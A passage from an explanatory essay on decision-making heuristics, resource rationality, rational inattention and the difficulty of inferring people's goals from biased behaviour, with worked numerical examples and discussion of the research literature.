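Feedback also influences which rule people use. Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked participants to play bank consultants and judge which of two companies deserved a loan, using six cues. Participants got no feedback on the first 24 pairs, but were told the right answers after that. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and for the other a weighted sum of all the cues did. At the start, about 30% of choices agreed with take-the-best. That share rose in the first group and fell in the second, although nobody had told the participants about either rule. This is good evidence that people can adapt, provided that they get prompt and accurate feedback. Many people who work with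 AI don't get such feedback. A judge who denies parole, for example, never learns whether the prisoner would have reoffended.

Learning the order of the cues can also be slow. Ben Newell and David Shanks gave participants 60 practice trials with four cues, and only 3 of 16 then searched the cues in order of validity. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that 60 trials were too few, because two of the cues had validities of 0.70 and 0.69, and telling them apart would take at least 100 trials even with perfect memory. This is a fair defence of the participants, but it also means that people may rarely have enough experience to follow take-the-best exactly. Mixing up two almost equally valid cues barely reduces accuracy, so the rule could still work well with a rough order. Şimşek and Buckmann found that a few examples are enough to make substantial progress in learning simple rules. *Simple trees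 in complex forests* (2016) presents, as a first proof of concept, a computer model that assembles take-the-best from separate rules for searching, stopping and deciding.

Researchers still disagree about how many people use such rules. *Homo heuristicus Outnumbered* (2011) disputes Gigerenzer and Brighton's claim that most people do, and criticises their reanalysis of an experiment on recognition. More recent work treats the rules as candidate theories and searches automatically for better theories. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) uses take-the-best, tallying and a weighted sum as its three standard accounts of choice, and *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) includes take-the-best and tallying in its starting theories.

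The bias-variance argument also has a mathematical weakness. The formula applies to squared error, but someone who says which of two cities is larger is either right or wrong. By that measure, variance can help. Suppose Arden has 100,000 more people than Brill. One rule always estimates Arden's lead as −100,000, so it always picks Brill. Another estimates −300,000 or +100,000 equally often. It has the same statistical bias as the first rule, more variance and twice the expected squared error, yet it picks the right city half the time.

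This weakens the explanation more than the results, because the tests counted correct choices directly. Buckmann and Şimşek also scored each mistake by the true difference between the two options and found much the same pattern. Gigerenzer and Brighton reply that the basic problem, a method too sensitive to chance features of a small sample, doesn't depend on how one chooses between models. That is reasonable as a general warning, but a designer can't use the formula to determine which rule will choose correctly more often.

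Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) raise a different problem with their finding that models between simple heuristics and full regression, which give some information less weight without discarding it, can beat both. If so, take-the-best succeeds because it limits the influence of unreliable information, and ignoring that information goes too far. The strong results for regularised regression in Buckmann and Şimşek's table support this view. Defenders of heuristics can answer that these models confirm their central point, because the models also accept some bias in return for lower variance. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite one such model as an example. Defenders can add that a person can follow take-the-best in her head, whereas a computer has to work out how far to shrink each weight. But this second answer defends take-the-best as a way to save effort, and less-is-more was supposed to make that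 defence unnecessary.

### What a designer could do

If a short rule is nearly as accurate as a complex model, a designer can give people the rule itself. A fast-and-frugal tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which every question has at least one answer that settles the matter, and the last question has two. Here is an invented one for the operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots:

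1. Is a person within two metres of the robot? If yes, stop it. If no, go on.
2. Has the robot left its planned route? If no, let it run. If yes, go on.
3. Is it carrying a load? If yes, stop it. If no, let it run.

The operator needs at most three facts, and anyone who reviews her decision later can see which one settled it. The order of the questions and the exits also show the priorities. To avoid injuries, this tree always stops a robot near a person, even though some of those stops will be unnecessary. But a robot on its planned route keeps running without a check of its load, even if the load is about to fall.

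Gigerenzer and Brighton place such trees in the same family as take-the-best, but take-the-best's success at comparing cities doesn't show that a tree will work in a warehouse. Someone would have to test the tree there, on new cases and against the alternatives, and revise it when the robots or the building change.

Another consequence is a preference for boosting, which means teaching people a skill that helps them make their own decisions, over nudging, which means steering their choices by changing how the options appear. A hospital that makes the AI's diagnosis the default entry in a form is nudging its radiologists. It would be boosting them if it taught them to turn the tool's percentages into counts of patients, so that they could work out what a flag means. Gigerenzer and Brighton's list of heuristics suggests when a nudge is safe. It includes the rule of doing nothing if there is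 a default, which they call ecologically rational when whoever set the default shares the chooser's values, or when the consequences are hard to foresee.

A person who has been given a boost can still disagree with the system and can use the skill elsewhere, including with a tool whose designers she has no reason to trust. But the skill takes time to learn, and a tired radiologist may not apply it. A default works even on someone who isn't paying attention, which is useful but makes a wrong default dangerous. AI tutors that teach people to plan are a more ambitious attempt at boosting.

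Gigerenzer also argues for AI informed by psychology, in which programmers build people's successful heuristics into machines. This would revive an older use of the word "heuristic". Gigerenzer and Brighton recount that it meant a method for making computers smart until the 1970s, and only later became an explanation of why people aren't smart. They mention managers who treat any customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. This rule identified inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model that used more information. In another test, a rule based on take-the-best was better than a Bayesian model at putting the most relevant articles first in a literature search.

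The same reasoning limits the proposal, because flexible methods do best with large samples and a fairly stable world. When millions of relevant examples are available, there is little reason to give a system a rule that suits a person who has seen only twenty. The case for simple rules is stronger where data are scarce or old data mislead.

A machine could also use a heuristic as a model of the person it is learning from. Peltola and Jokinen (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, rewrote take-the-best as a probability model and used it to interpret biased feedback about preferences in a simulated learning task. If a teacher decides on one cue and stops, her choice gives no information about the cues she never reached. A system that assumes she weighed every cue would wrongly infer that those cues don't matter to her.

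## Thinking as a scarce resource used well

Take-the-best and tallying each do well in some settings and badly in others, so a person who knows both still has to choose between them. In resource rationality, the choice depends on how good the resulting decisions are and how much time and attention they take. A person could spend that time and attention on something else, so a rule that gives slightly worse decisions much faster may be the better one to use.

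### From the cost of search to the cost of thought

The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that people making a decision should take into account the effort of working it out. In Stigler's 1961 account, a car buyer counts the expense of visiting another dealer but not the effort of comparing the cars afterwards. With the same facts, one buyer may look only at the prices, while another does far more thinking by imagining every situation in which she might use each car.

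AI researchers needed a theory that covered the effort of thinking, because a program that always finds the best action may finish too late for it to be useful. Eric Horvitz worked on the problem from the late 1980s, and in 1995 Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian developed bounded optimality, a standard that ranks programs instead of actions. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine could run would do better there.

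Suppose a delivery robot can run either of two programs. One finds the shortest route in ten seconds, and the other finds a slightly longer route in a tenth of a second. If people and trolleys keep moving into the robot's path, so that it needs a new route every few seconds, the quick program is better. On a processor a hundred times faster, the thorough one might be better. Some program always meets this standard, because the comparison includes only programs that the machine can run.

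*Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman, 2015) turned this idea about machines into a method for studying the human mind. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gave the fullest version of the method.

### The criterion

On their account, the best heuristic h is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ)]

The choice is among the heuristics that the person's brain can carry out. The first term is the value to her of the judgement or decision that the heuristic produces. E averages over the situations she might be in, given her observations and existing beliefs. The second term is the opportunity cost of the time t that the heuristic takes and the mental resources ρ, such as working memory, that it uses or blocks. This is what the time and resources would have been worth in some other use.

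For example, someone choosing a phone contract might value her time at 20 cents a minute (the figures are invented). Comparing the monthly prices takes five minutes and saves her €12 on average, which leaves €11 after subtracting the value of her time. Working out every likely pattern of use takes an hour and saves €20, which leaves €8, so she should just compare the prices. If she were buying 50 contracts for a firm, the same amount of thought would save €600 or €1,000, and she should spend the hour. The criterion therefore doesn't always favour quick rules. Lieder and Griffiths remark that thousands of hours of astrophysics can be resource-rational for someone who values that knowledge enough.

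The phone customer doesn't have to do this sum herself; she just uses the rule she has ended up with. Stigler gave his buyer a problem to solve, whereas Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution, childhood development and learning have already solved most such problems, at least roughly. They also relax the criterion for people who know little about their environment, for whom the best heuristic is the one that does best on average across all the environments that fit their experience.

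People still need a way to choose between the rules they have. Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his 2018 doctoral thesis, proposes that they learn to predict from a problem's features how well each rule will do and how long it will take. A model based on this idea reproduced the behaviour of the people who played bank consultants in Rieskamp and Otto's experiment, and who gradually used take-the-best more where it worked and less where it didn't. This partly answers the question the toolbox theory left open, though this kind of learning also depends on feedback.

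### Anchoring as stopping early

The method has five steps, which Lieder's work on anchoring illustrates.

1. Describe the task and its ideal solution. In anchoring, a person is estimating an unknown quantity, and the ideal is to apply Bayes' rule to everything she knows.
2. Propose a class of procedures that a mind could use to approximate the ideal, with their costs and the value of greater accuracy. Lieder supposed that people start from the number in front of them and try out random adjustments, tending to keep those that make the estimate more plausible. Each adjustment takes time.
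3. Find the procedure with the best trade-off. Here it is the number of adjustments that makes the cost of error plus the cost of time as low as possible.
4. Compare the prediction with what people do.
5. If the two differ, revise the description of the task or of the mind's limits and start again. Stop once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still fall short of the model.

Suppose each adjustment halves the distance to the right answer, each point of error costs 1 cent, and each adjustment takes 4 cents' worth of time. (These figures are invented too, and in Lieder's model the adjustments are random.) Someone who starts 40 points too low gains 20 cents from the first adjustment, 10 from the second and 5 from the third. A fourth would gain only 2.5 cents, so she should stop while she is still 5 points too low. Someone who starts 40 points too high should stop 5 points too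 high, so their estimates differ because of where they started, even though both have used their time as well as they could. In a simulation Lieder shows, the starting point no longer mattered after 250 adjustments, but the best number of adjustments was very small.

The model predicts how anchoring should change with the costs of adjustment and error. If an adjustment costs 8 cents, the person should stop after two, 10 points from the answer. If instead each point of error costs 2 cents, she should make a fourth adjustment and finish 2.5 points away. Lieder and his colleagues tested both predictions in two experiments. Participants anchored more when time was more costly and less when errors were more costly, whether the experimenters supplied the starting number or participants came up with it themselves.

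These predictions came before the experiments, which counts in the model's favour. But any theory in which people stop adjusting because effort is tiresome predicts changes in the same directions, so the results don't show that participants made the best number of adjustments. The model also takes the starting point as given, so it explains why people don't move far enough from the number on a wheel of fortune but not why they start from it. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying for accuracy didn't reduce the wheel's effect. Lieder reports that his model accounts for the effect of incentives and for how three other conditions alter it, which may explain why payment helps in some experiments and not in others.

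### Extreme outcomes and missing effort

People also overestimate how often extreme events happen, such as terrorist attacks and lottery wins. Lieder derives this from a limit on how many outcomes a person can imagine before she decides. If she can imagine only a few, she should pick each outcome o with a probability proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − ū|

where p(o) is the outcome's real probability, u(o) its value and ū the average value of past events. Suppose that 99% of journeys go normally, at 1 unit above average, and 1% end in an accident, at 100 units below. The two weights are 0.99 and 1, so about half of the journeys that she imagines should be accidents. She should then give each imagined accident less weight to compensate, but she can't compensate fully with so few. Lieder tested this by comparing how extreme people thought various events were with how far they overestimated their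 frequency. As predicted, the more extreme events had the larger overestimates.

A person might even do well to imagine only one outcome before choosing. If one of two buttons pays out 70% of the time and the other 30%, people tend to press the first on about 70% of trials. They are then right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, whereas always pressing the first would make them right 70% of the time. Edward Vul and colleagues worked out how many mental simulations someone should run before each choice to earn the most over a series of choices. If carrying out an action takes at most three times as long as simulating it, the best number is one, and a person who runs one simulation per choice would press the first button on about 70% of trials. The best number rises when more is at stake. This fits earlier experiments, in which people moved towards always choosing the better option as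 the payments grew.

Lieder and Griffiths report that in one planning task people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between quality and time, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55% of the time. In a task with several bets, Lieder puts the figure at no more than 88%. People can also err by thinking too much. When they judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they collect more evidence than the optimal stopping rule requires, and so answer too slowly.

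The most impressive result came from a computer search for good strategies in the task with bets, where participants could uncover each bet's payoffs one at a time, at a cost. When the stakes were low and one outcome was much more likely than the rest, the search produced a rule that nobody had described before. The rule checks only what each bet pays in the most likely outcome and takes the first bet that pays enough. In one version, where uncovering a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent and the highest payoff was 25 cents, the threshold was about 16 cents. The rule combines satisficing with take-the-best. A later experiment found that people used it often in the environments where it was the best rule. The theory had predicted a specific procedure, which is harder to do by luck than predicting the direction of an error.

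### Rational inattention

Economists apply the same reasoning to information. In rational inattention, a model that Christopher Sims proposed, a person chooses how much information to take in, and each unit takes attention, even when the information is free of charge. A bank customer can look up her balance at any time, but because looking takes attention, she may keep spending without checking as it falls.

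The model measures uncertainty by entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ · log(pₖ)

where pₖ is the probability that she gives to possibility k. Entropy is highest when every possibility is equally likely and zero when she is certain. The information that she takes in, I, is the average fall in entropy between her beliefs before and after looking. If she learns by asking yes-or-no questions at a fixed price each, the cost is proportional to the number that she expects to ask. She then chooses what to learn and what to do so as to maximise

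E[u(a, s)] − λ · I

Here s is the state of the world, a is her action, u is the payoff and λ is the price of information. (This λ has nothing to do with loss aversion.)

In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay (2015) worked out how such a person chooses. The derivation takes four steps.

1. Learning something that doesn't change her action is a waste. Her whole strategy therefore comes down to P(a|s), the probability that she takes action a when the state is s. The information that she needs is the average of log[P(a|s) / P(a)], where P(a) is how often she takes action a overall.
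2. Suppose that in state s she shifts a little probability towards action a. For each unit of probability, this adds u(a, s) to her payoff and λ · log[P(a|s) / P(a)] to her costs.
3. At the optimum, the payoff minus the cost must be the same for every action that she sometimes takes. Otherwise she could gain by shifting probability from one to another. So u(a, s) − λ · log[P(a|s) / P(a)] equals some number k(s) that doesn't depend on a.
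4. Solving for P(a|s), and making the probabilities add up to 1, gives

P(a|s) = P(a) · exp(u(a, s)/λ) ÷ Σ_b P(b) · exp(u(b, s)/λ)

where the sum runs over all her options b. This is noisily rational choice. She picks better options more often but not always, and her mistakes come from things that she decided weren't worth finding out. If she had no reason to prefer any option before looking, the P(a) terms cancel and leave the plain exponential formula, which many AI systems assume when they infer what people want from their choices.

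Take two equally likely states, with a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula gives

accuracy = exp(1/λ) ÷ (exp(1/λ) + 1)

which is 88% at λ = 0.5 and 73% at λ = 1. The table shows why she stops there. Each net payoff is the accuracy minus λ times the information, measured with natural logarithms.

| Accuracy | Information needed | Net payoff at λ = 0.5 | Net payoff at λ = 1 |
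|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 73% | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 88% | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

The last few points of accuracy take the most information. Going from a guess (50%) to 88% accuracy takes 0.33 units of information. Going from 88% to certainty takes about as much, 0.36 units, but adds only 12 points of accuracy instead of 38. At λ = 1, certainty is worth less than guessing once the information it requires is taken into account.

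Her prior beliefs also matter. If she already gives one answer a probability of 88% or more, then at λ = 0.5 her best choice is to pick it without looking. At that λ, someone checking a machine she knows to be right nine times out of ten would approve everything if both kinds of mistake were equally bad for her. Higher stakes make looking more worthwhile. Doubling every payoff is equivalent to halving λ, so a person with λ = 1 reaches 88% accuracy when a right answer is worth 2.

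The model also avoids an old problem with the plain formula. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to take a train or a red bus, and the company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. The plain formula gives each option a third, which raises the share of bus journeys from a half to two thirds. In Matějka and McKay's model, a traveller who knows that the buses are equally fast ignores one of them, and the bus share stays at a half.

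### A test with coloured balls

In Sims's early version, people have a fixed amount of attention to divide, while in Matějka and McKay's they can use more when more is at stake. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, used existing experiments to test the fixed version. In one, by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, participants saw 100 red and blue balls and said whether 49 or 51 were red. A right answer raised their chance of a cash prize by between 5 and 95 percentage points. Pooled accuracy was 67% for 5 points, 71% for 40, 72% for 70 and 75% for 95.

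Participants playing for 5 points could have done better by attending as they did for 95, so their attention wasn't fixed and they must have been holding some back. Caplin and colleagues also found evidence against fixed attention in tasks where people counted balls or picked out the most common shape. They found no strong evidence against it when people judged the size of an angle, perhaps because extra effort doesn't help much there. In the ball tasks, the choices also met the general conditions for someone who weighs the effort of learning against its benefit.

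The exponential formula fits the same figures much worse. A λ of about 7 matches the accuracy at 5 points but implies almost no mistakes at 40. A λ of about 86 matches the accuracy at 95 points but implies 51% accuracy at 5, barely better than guessing. Pooling may explain part of the misfit, since a mixture of very attentive and very inattentive people would flatten the curve. Still, people's attention responds to incentives far less sharply than a single λ implies, and a designer who estimates λ in a low-stakes trial shouldn't expect it to hold when the stakes rise.

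### Could any behaviour count against it?

A researcher who can freely choose the costs of processing information can make almost any behaviour look optimal. If someone ignores a base rate, the researcher can suppose that base rates are hard to process. In *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) gave this worry mathematical support. They showed that, for given prior beliefs, rational inattention with suitable information costs can reproduce any model in a broad family where people choose the option with the highest value plus random noise.

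In *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention*, Denti and Ravid (2023) reached a similar result for situations where people's choices affect each other. They assumed only that better information costs more and that people can choose freely what to learn. In most such situations, behaviour then looks the same as if people had simply been given their information, although their welfare can differ. In the earlier example, a person who is given a signal that is right 88% of the time gets 0.88, while one who acquires it at λ = 0.5 keeps 0.72 after the information cost, yet an observer sees the same choices from both.

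Lieder and Griffiths call the freedom to revise assumptions a "double-edged sword". They respond that mental limits are real and measurable, so researchers should measure them separately, for example with tests of working memory. When researchers can't do this, they should judge a model by how well it predicts behaviour it wasn't built to explain. Lieder and Griffiths concede that such measurements remain difficult, which makes the models hard to refute in practice. They had seen no evidence that researchers leave failed analyses unpublished, but they accept that it might happen.

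The reply works better for some studies than for others. Caplin and colleagues varied the stakes but kept the task the same, so the costs that explained one choice had to explain the rest, and the fixed-attention model failed. The rule for choosing bets also passed a test it could have failed, unlike an explanation that introduces a new cost for each new error.

### Who could find the optimum?

Working out how much to think about a decision can be harder than the decision itself. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, commenting on Lieder and Griffiths's article, argue that a serious version of the theory must assume that people optimally trade off the quality of a decision against the effort of reaching it, and that common sense shows they don't. Lieder and Griffiths reply that requiring people to always make this trade-off perfectly contradicts their theory, because finding the perfect trade-off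 would also use up resources. A resource-rational person will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes think for too long. They judge her way of deciding by how well it performs on average in the environment to which she has adapted.

This shifts the difficulty to evolution and learning, which can't search every possible strategy either. Lieder and Griffiths accept that people's heuristics will therefore be only roughly resource-rational. They expect the method to work worst where people are still adapting to a new environment, or where mistakes have few consequences. Someone in her first weeks with an unfamiliar AI tool is still adapting.

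Isaac Davis supports the general approach but makes a related criticism in *Rational representations of uncertainty*. He objects to the habit of starting from the ideal Bayesian answer and asking how a limited mind would approximate it. For many common problems, even an approximation of fixed accuracy takes an unmanageable amount of computation. In other cases, a rule that doesn't imitate Bayes' rule does better with the same resources. He wants researchers to ask how people represent a problem as well as how they compute with it. The criterion allows for this, since it can compare any procedures that a brain can carry out. But allowing for different representations also gives researchers more assumptions to adjust, which makes independent measurement more important.

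### Simon's objection

Simon's house-seller searched, adjusted her standard and stopped, without maximising anything. A follower of Simon could therefore say that resource rationality brings back the optimiser Simon rejected, with more constraints.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that the researcher does the optimising, and that the resulting strategies are often simple. For instance, Andrew Caplin and colleagues showed in 2011 that satisficing with an adjustable standard is optimal in certain problems where gathering information takes time or effort. On this view, the theory explains why Simon's seller behaves sensibly without assuming that she does any calculations.

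That answers the complaint about what goes on in people's heads, but the researcher still has to know the options, the outcomes and their probabilities. Even the relaxed criterion requires a list of possible environments and their probabilities, and Simon was most concerned with problems where nobody could write down such a list. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that researchers had so far used these models, and the automatic search for strategies, only on laboratory tasks whose structure was simple and fully known.

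### A method or a verdict?

Lieder and Griffiths stress that they are offering a research method, not judging how rational people are. Assuming that the mind uses its resources well helps researchers narrow down the countless possible hypotheses. If the resulting model succeeds, the assumption was useful, but it may still be false. They write that people "may be far from rational in certain situations".

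In his thesis summary, Lieder goes further. He presents resource rationality as a realistic standard of human rationality and says his results refute the view that anchoring shows people to be fundamentally irrational. The 2020 article also goes further, proposing to redefine a cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality, but it requires researchers to measure the person's actual limits before using the theory this way. Fitting the data isn't enough for the derivation of anchoring to meet that condition.

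Lieder and Griffiths point out that a memory strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold four. Likewise, a radiologist who accepts an AI tool's flag after a brief look may be using her time well or neglecting her work. A λ fitted to her choices would describe both cases equally well, so to tell them apart, someone would have to measure separately how long a proper check takes and what else she could do with the time.

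## Whether goals can be learned from flawed choices

An observer at least knows that the radiologist is supposed to want a correct diagnosis. A system that learns from a teacher often has to work out both what she wants and how well she pursues it from the same behaviour. Reward inference means working out what a person wants from what she does, chooses or says. Researchers write the answer as a reward function, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers.

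A robot that just copies its teacher repeats her mistakes, and copying works poorly when the robot is in a building she has never entered or has a body unlike hers. If the robot knows her goal, it can plan for these new cases itself.

### From behaviour to goals

Reward inference applies Bayes' rule to a list of possible goals:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The learner calculates the right-hand side for every goal on the list, then scales the results to add up to 1. P(goal) is the prior, or how likely the goal seemed beforehand. P(behaviour | goal) has to come from a model of how someone with that goal would act. In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) call this a forward model, because it runs from goals to behaviour, and the reasoning from behaviour back to goals an inverse model.

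In a hypothetical example, a chess player makes a move that loses her queen, and the game, four moves later. Before the move, an observer thinks there is a 99% chance that she wants to win and a 1% chance that she wants to lose, perhaps to please a child. If he assumes that she plays perfectly, he concludes that she wants to lose, because a perfect player who wanted to win would never make this move.

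If he instead assumes that she looks only two moves ahead, the move seems as good to her as two others, so a player who wants to win makes it a third of the time. A player who wants to lose can't see the trap either and would probably pick a more obvious blunder, so he assumes that she would make this move a tenth of the time. The two products are 0.99 × ⅓ = 0.33 and 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that she wants to win rises to 99.7%. This change comes only from the model of the player, since the move and the prior are the same in both cases.

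Most work on reward inference assumes noisily rational choice, the exponential formula that also comes out of rational inattention:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here β is 1/λ, so a high β means she nearly always picks the best action and β = 0 means she picks at random. The formula allows for mistakes, but it treats them as random and makes serious ones rare. If she repeatedly makes the same serious mistake, a learner that uses this formula will start to infer that she wants the result.

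### Opposite goals, identical behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't work out both a person's goals and her flaws from her behaviour without assuming anything about the flaws. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of her skill and psychological biases. A pair (p, R) fits her if p applied to R gives what she does. They assume the learner already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so watching her for longer can't help.

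Someone who always takes an apple over cake may prefer apples and choose what she prefers, or she may prefer cake and always choose what she likes least. The second explanation sounds absurd, but it predicts exactly the same choices. Any such explanation pairs a reward function with a planner that turns it into choices. Negating the reward function and reversing the planner to match leaves the predicted choices unchanged. In fact, every reward function fits her behaviour if the planner ignores it and simply outputs what she does.

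When several theories fit the facts equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R), a planning method and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the pair into its opposite adds only a couple of symbols to the program, so the two are about equally simple.

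The shortest programs that describe a person's goals and how she pursues them are likely to be absurd. One such program gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she would do anyway and 0 for everything else, and has her pursue this reward perfectly. It needs little beyond a description of her behaviour, and it implies that she has never made a mistake. A sensible account must specify much more, such as when and how strongly anchoring affects her. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

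The result about opposite goals is proven, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that sensible accounts are more complex. They support this with informal arguments, for instance that people from different cultures disagree about what is rational. The proven result is a serious problem even without the conjecture, because a system that settled on −R would work against the person in everything it did.

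### Assumptions that get around it

People guess each other's goals all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

The most obvious assumption is that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational. A learner can start by modeling a person's choices as noisily rational and then adjust that model to fit the data, which rules out the interpretation that she always chooses what she likes least. The learner can also observe her on tasks where her goal is already known. If she is asked to steer a robot arm to a marked spot and keeps overshooting, the learner can allow for overshooting later, when her target is unknown. This assumes that she accepted the goal of the exercise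 and that she makes the same kind of error elsewhere.

Resource rationality could also supply the assumption that a person makes good use of limited thinking. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach and think it would be extremely difficult in practice. They also object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. Lieder and Griffiths could answer that people keep learning throughout their lives, and that this learning serves their own goals. Even so, an AI using this assumption couldn't tell whether a radiologist skips a check because it takes a lot of effort or because she cares little about the answer.

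A more radical option is to look at how the person reaches her decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, three kings and two tens, and only the other two tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to hold them, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice decides to stay in and have him show his cards. She may have done so because she wants money and expects to win, judging by the cards. Or she may be romantically interested in Bob and hope to flatter him with a big win, because she expects to lose, judging by his behaviour. The two goals are opposites in this hand and lead to the same action, but the calculations behind it differ.

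This works well when Alice is a short program with clearly named variables. If Alice is human, someone would have to know which of her brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob, and that interpretation requires further assumptions.

### When a flaw gives more away

With the right assumptions about a person's flaws, a learner may do better than it would with a flawless teacher. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this with a range of biases. (In this section "bias" always means the psychological kind.) They started from the Bellman equation, which defines perfect planning when one choice leads to another:

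V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r + γ · V(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in situation s. For each action a, the equation adds the immediate reward r to the value of the next situation s′, and averages over the situations the action might lead to. V(s) is the highest of these averages. The number γ, just below 1 for a patient planner, reduces the weight of later rewards. A perfect planner starts with a guess at every V, applies the equation repeatedly until the values settle, and then takes the best action in each situation.

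For example, a planner at a fork can go left for an immediate reward of 1, which ends the task, or go right for no immediate reward but reach a place worth 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the right path is worth 2.7, so the planner takes it. With γ = 0.2, the right path is worth 0.6, so the planner goes left. Chan and colleagues created each bias by changing one part of the equation in this way.

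| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Better actions are only more likely | Noisy choice |
| Probabilities of outcomes | The world seems more predictable than it is, or less | Illusion of control, or its opposite |
| Probabilities of outcomes | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
| Immediate reward | Large amounts count for less, and losses are multiplied by a constant | Loss aversion, as in prospect theory |
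| Adding present and future | The best moment counts instead of the total | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting of the future | A smaller γ, a limit on the number of steps, or a steep drop followed by a gentle one | Three kinds of short-sightedness |

They then generated 20 random decision problems. Each had ten situations with two actions apiece, and each action could lead to either of two situations. Three situations paid a reward, and each reward could take four values, giving 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidate goals. A simulated person with one of these goals and one of the biases acted for 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner was given the type and strength of her bias and applied Bayes' rule exactly. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to her true goal, so lower was better.

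After 30 steps, the learner did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion. Moderate optimism gave the best result, followed by a setting of the illusion-of-control model at which people see the world as more random than it is, and then mild noise.

This comparison uses the best setting of each bias. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the comparison shows only that a bias can help.

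A simple case from their proofs shows how. One button always gives a reward of θ and the other gives nothing. A rational person presses the first button every time, whether θ is 1 or 3, so her choices give no information about the size of θ. A noisy person with β = 1 presses it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Given enough presses, the learner can infer θ, but only if it knows β, because a person with β = 2 and θ = 1 also presses the first button 88% of the time. The exception may have a similar explanation, since their model treats a loss-averse person as a perfect planner with distorted rewards, who also ignores any difference that doesn't change which action is best.

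### The driving example

Chan and colleagues also tried a more realistic problem, in which a simulated driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up her speed. The learner has to work out which of four weights she gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. One who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges if she cares little about speed, but if she cares a lot, she starts to overtake the front car on the right and goes off the road.

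The scores were 0.69 for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 0.82 for five and 1.38 for seven. These scores mean that the learner typically gave the true weight a probability of about 50%, 44% and 25%, respectively. With four candidates, it would assign 25% without observing any driving, so it learned practically nothing from the best driver.

All of these people were simulated. Chan and colleagues explain that they couldn't choose which biases real participants would have, and that nobody could check the answers because a real person's true reward function is unknown. The learner also knew exactly how many steps each simulated driver planned ahead. The result is therefore about how much information flawed behaviour contains, and nobody has the model of a real driver that would be needed to extract it.

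One possible practical use is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that a robot can learn more from them. This might suit a teacher in a simulator, but it would be dangerous on a real road, because the informative demonstrations are those in which the driver goes off the road.

### Treating bias as noise

Chan and colleagues found that assuming ordinary noise when the person has some other bias did far more damage than the biases themselves. It could leave the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. With 64 equally likely goals, the prior gives the true goal a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.2 (lower is better). A learner that has become confident in a wrong goal and gives the true one a probability of 1/1,000 has a log loss of 6.9.

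In one example, a person in a grid of squares has a small reward nearby and a large one farther away. She can see only four steps ahead, so she walks to the small one. A learner that assumes her mistakes are random takes this as evidence that the far reward can't be much better than the near one, and becomes more confident of this with each trip she makes.

The learner's model of the person didn't have to be exact, though. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that treated the person's mistakes as random noise. A learner also did better than the one that assumed noise when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, planning a fixed number of steps ahead and discounting future rewards heavily (a low γ).

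### How accurate does the model have to be?

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred goal. For example, a woman might set a dial just as the learner expects, except that one very unusual goal would make her a billion times more likely to set it extremely close to 0.3712. That range is so narrow that the quirk barely changes her behaviour overall. But if she does set the dial to 0.3712, the unusual goal is by far the best explanation, and the learner, whose model leaves out the quirk, infers an entirely different one. Hong and colleagues proved that a quirk like this can be constructed for any set of observations when actions vary continuously.

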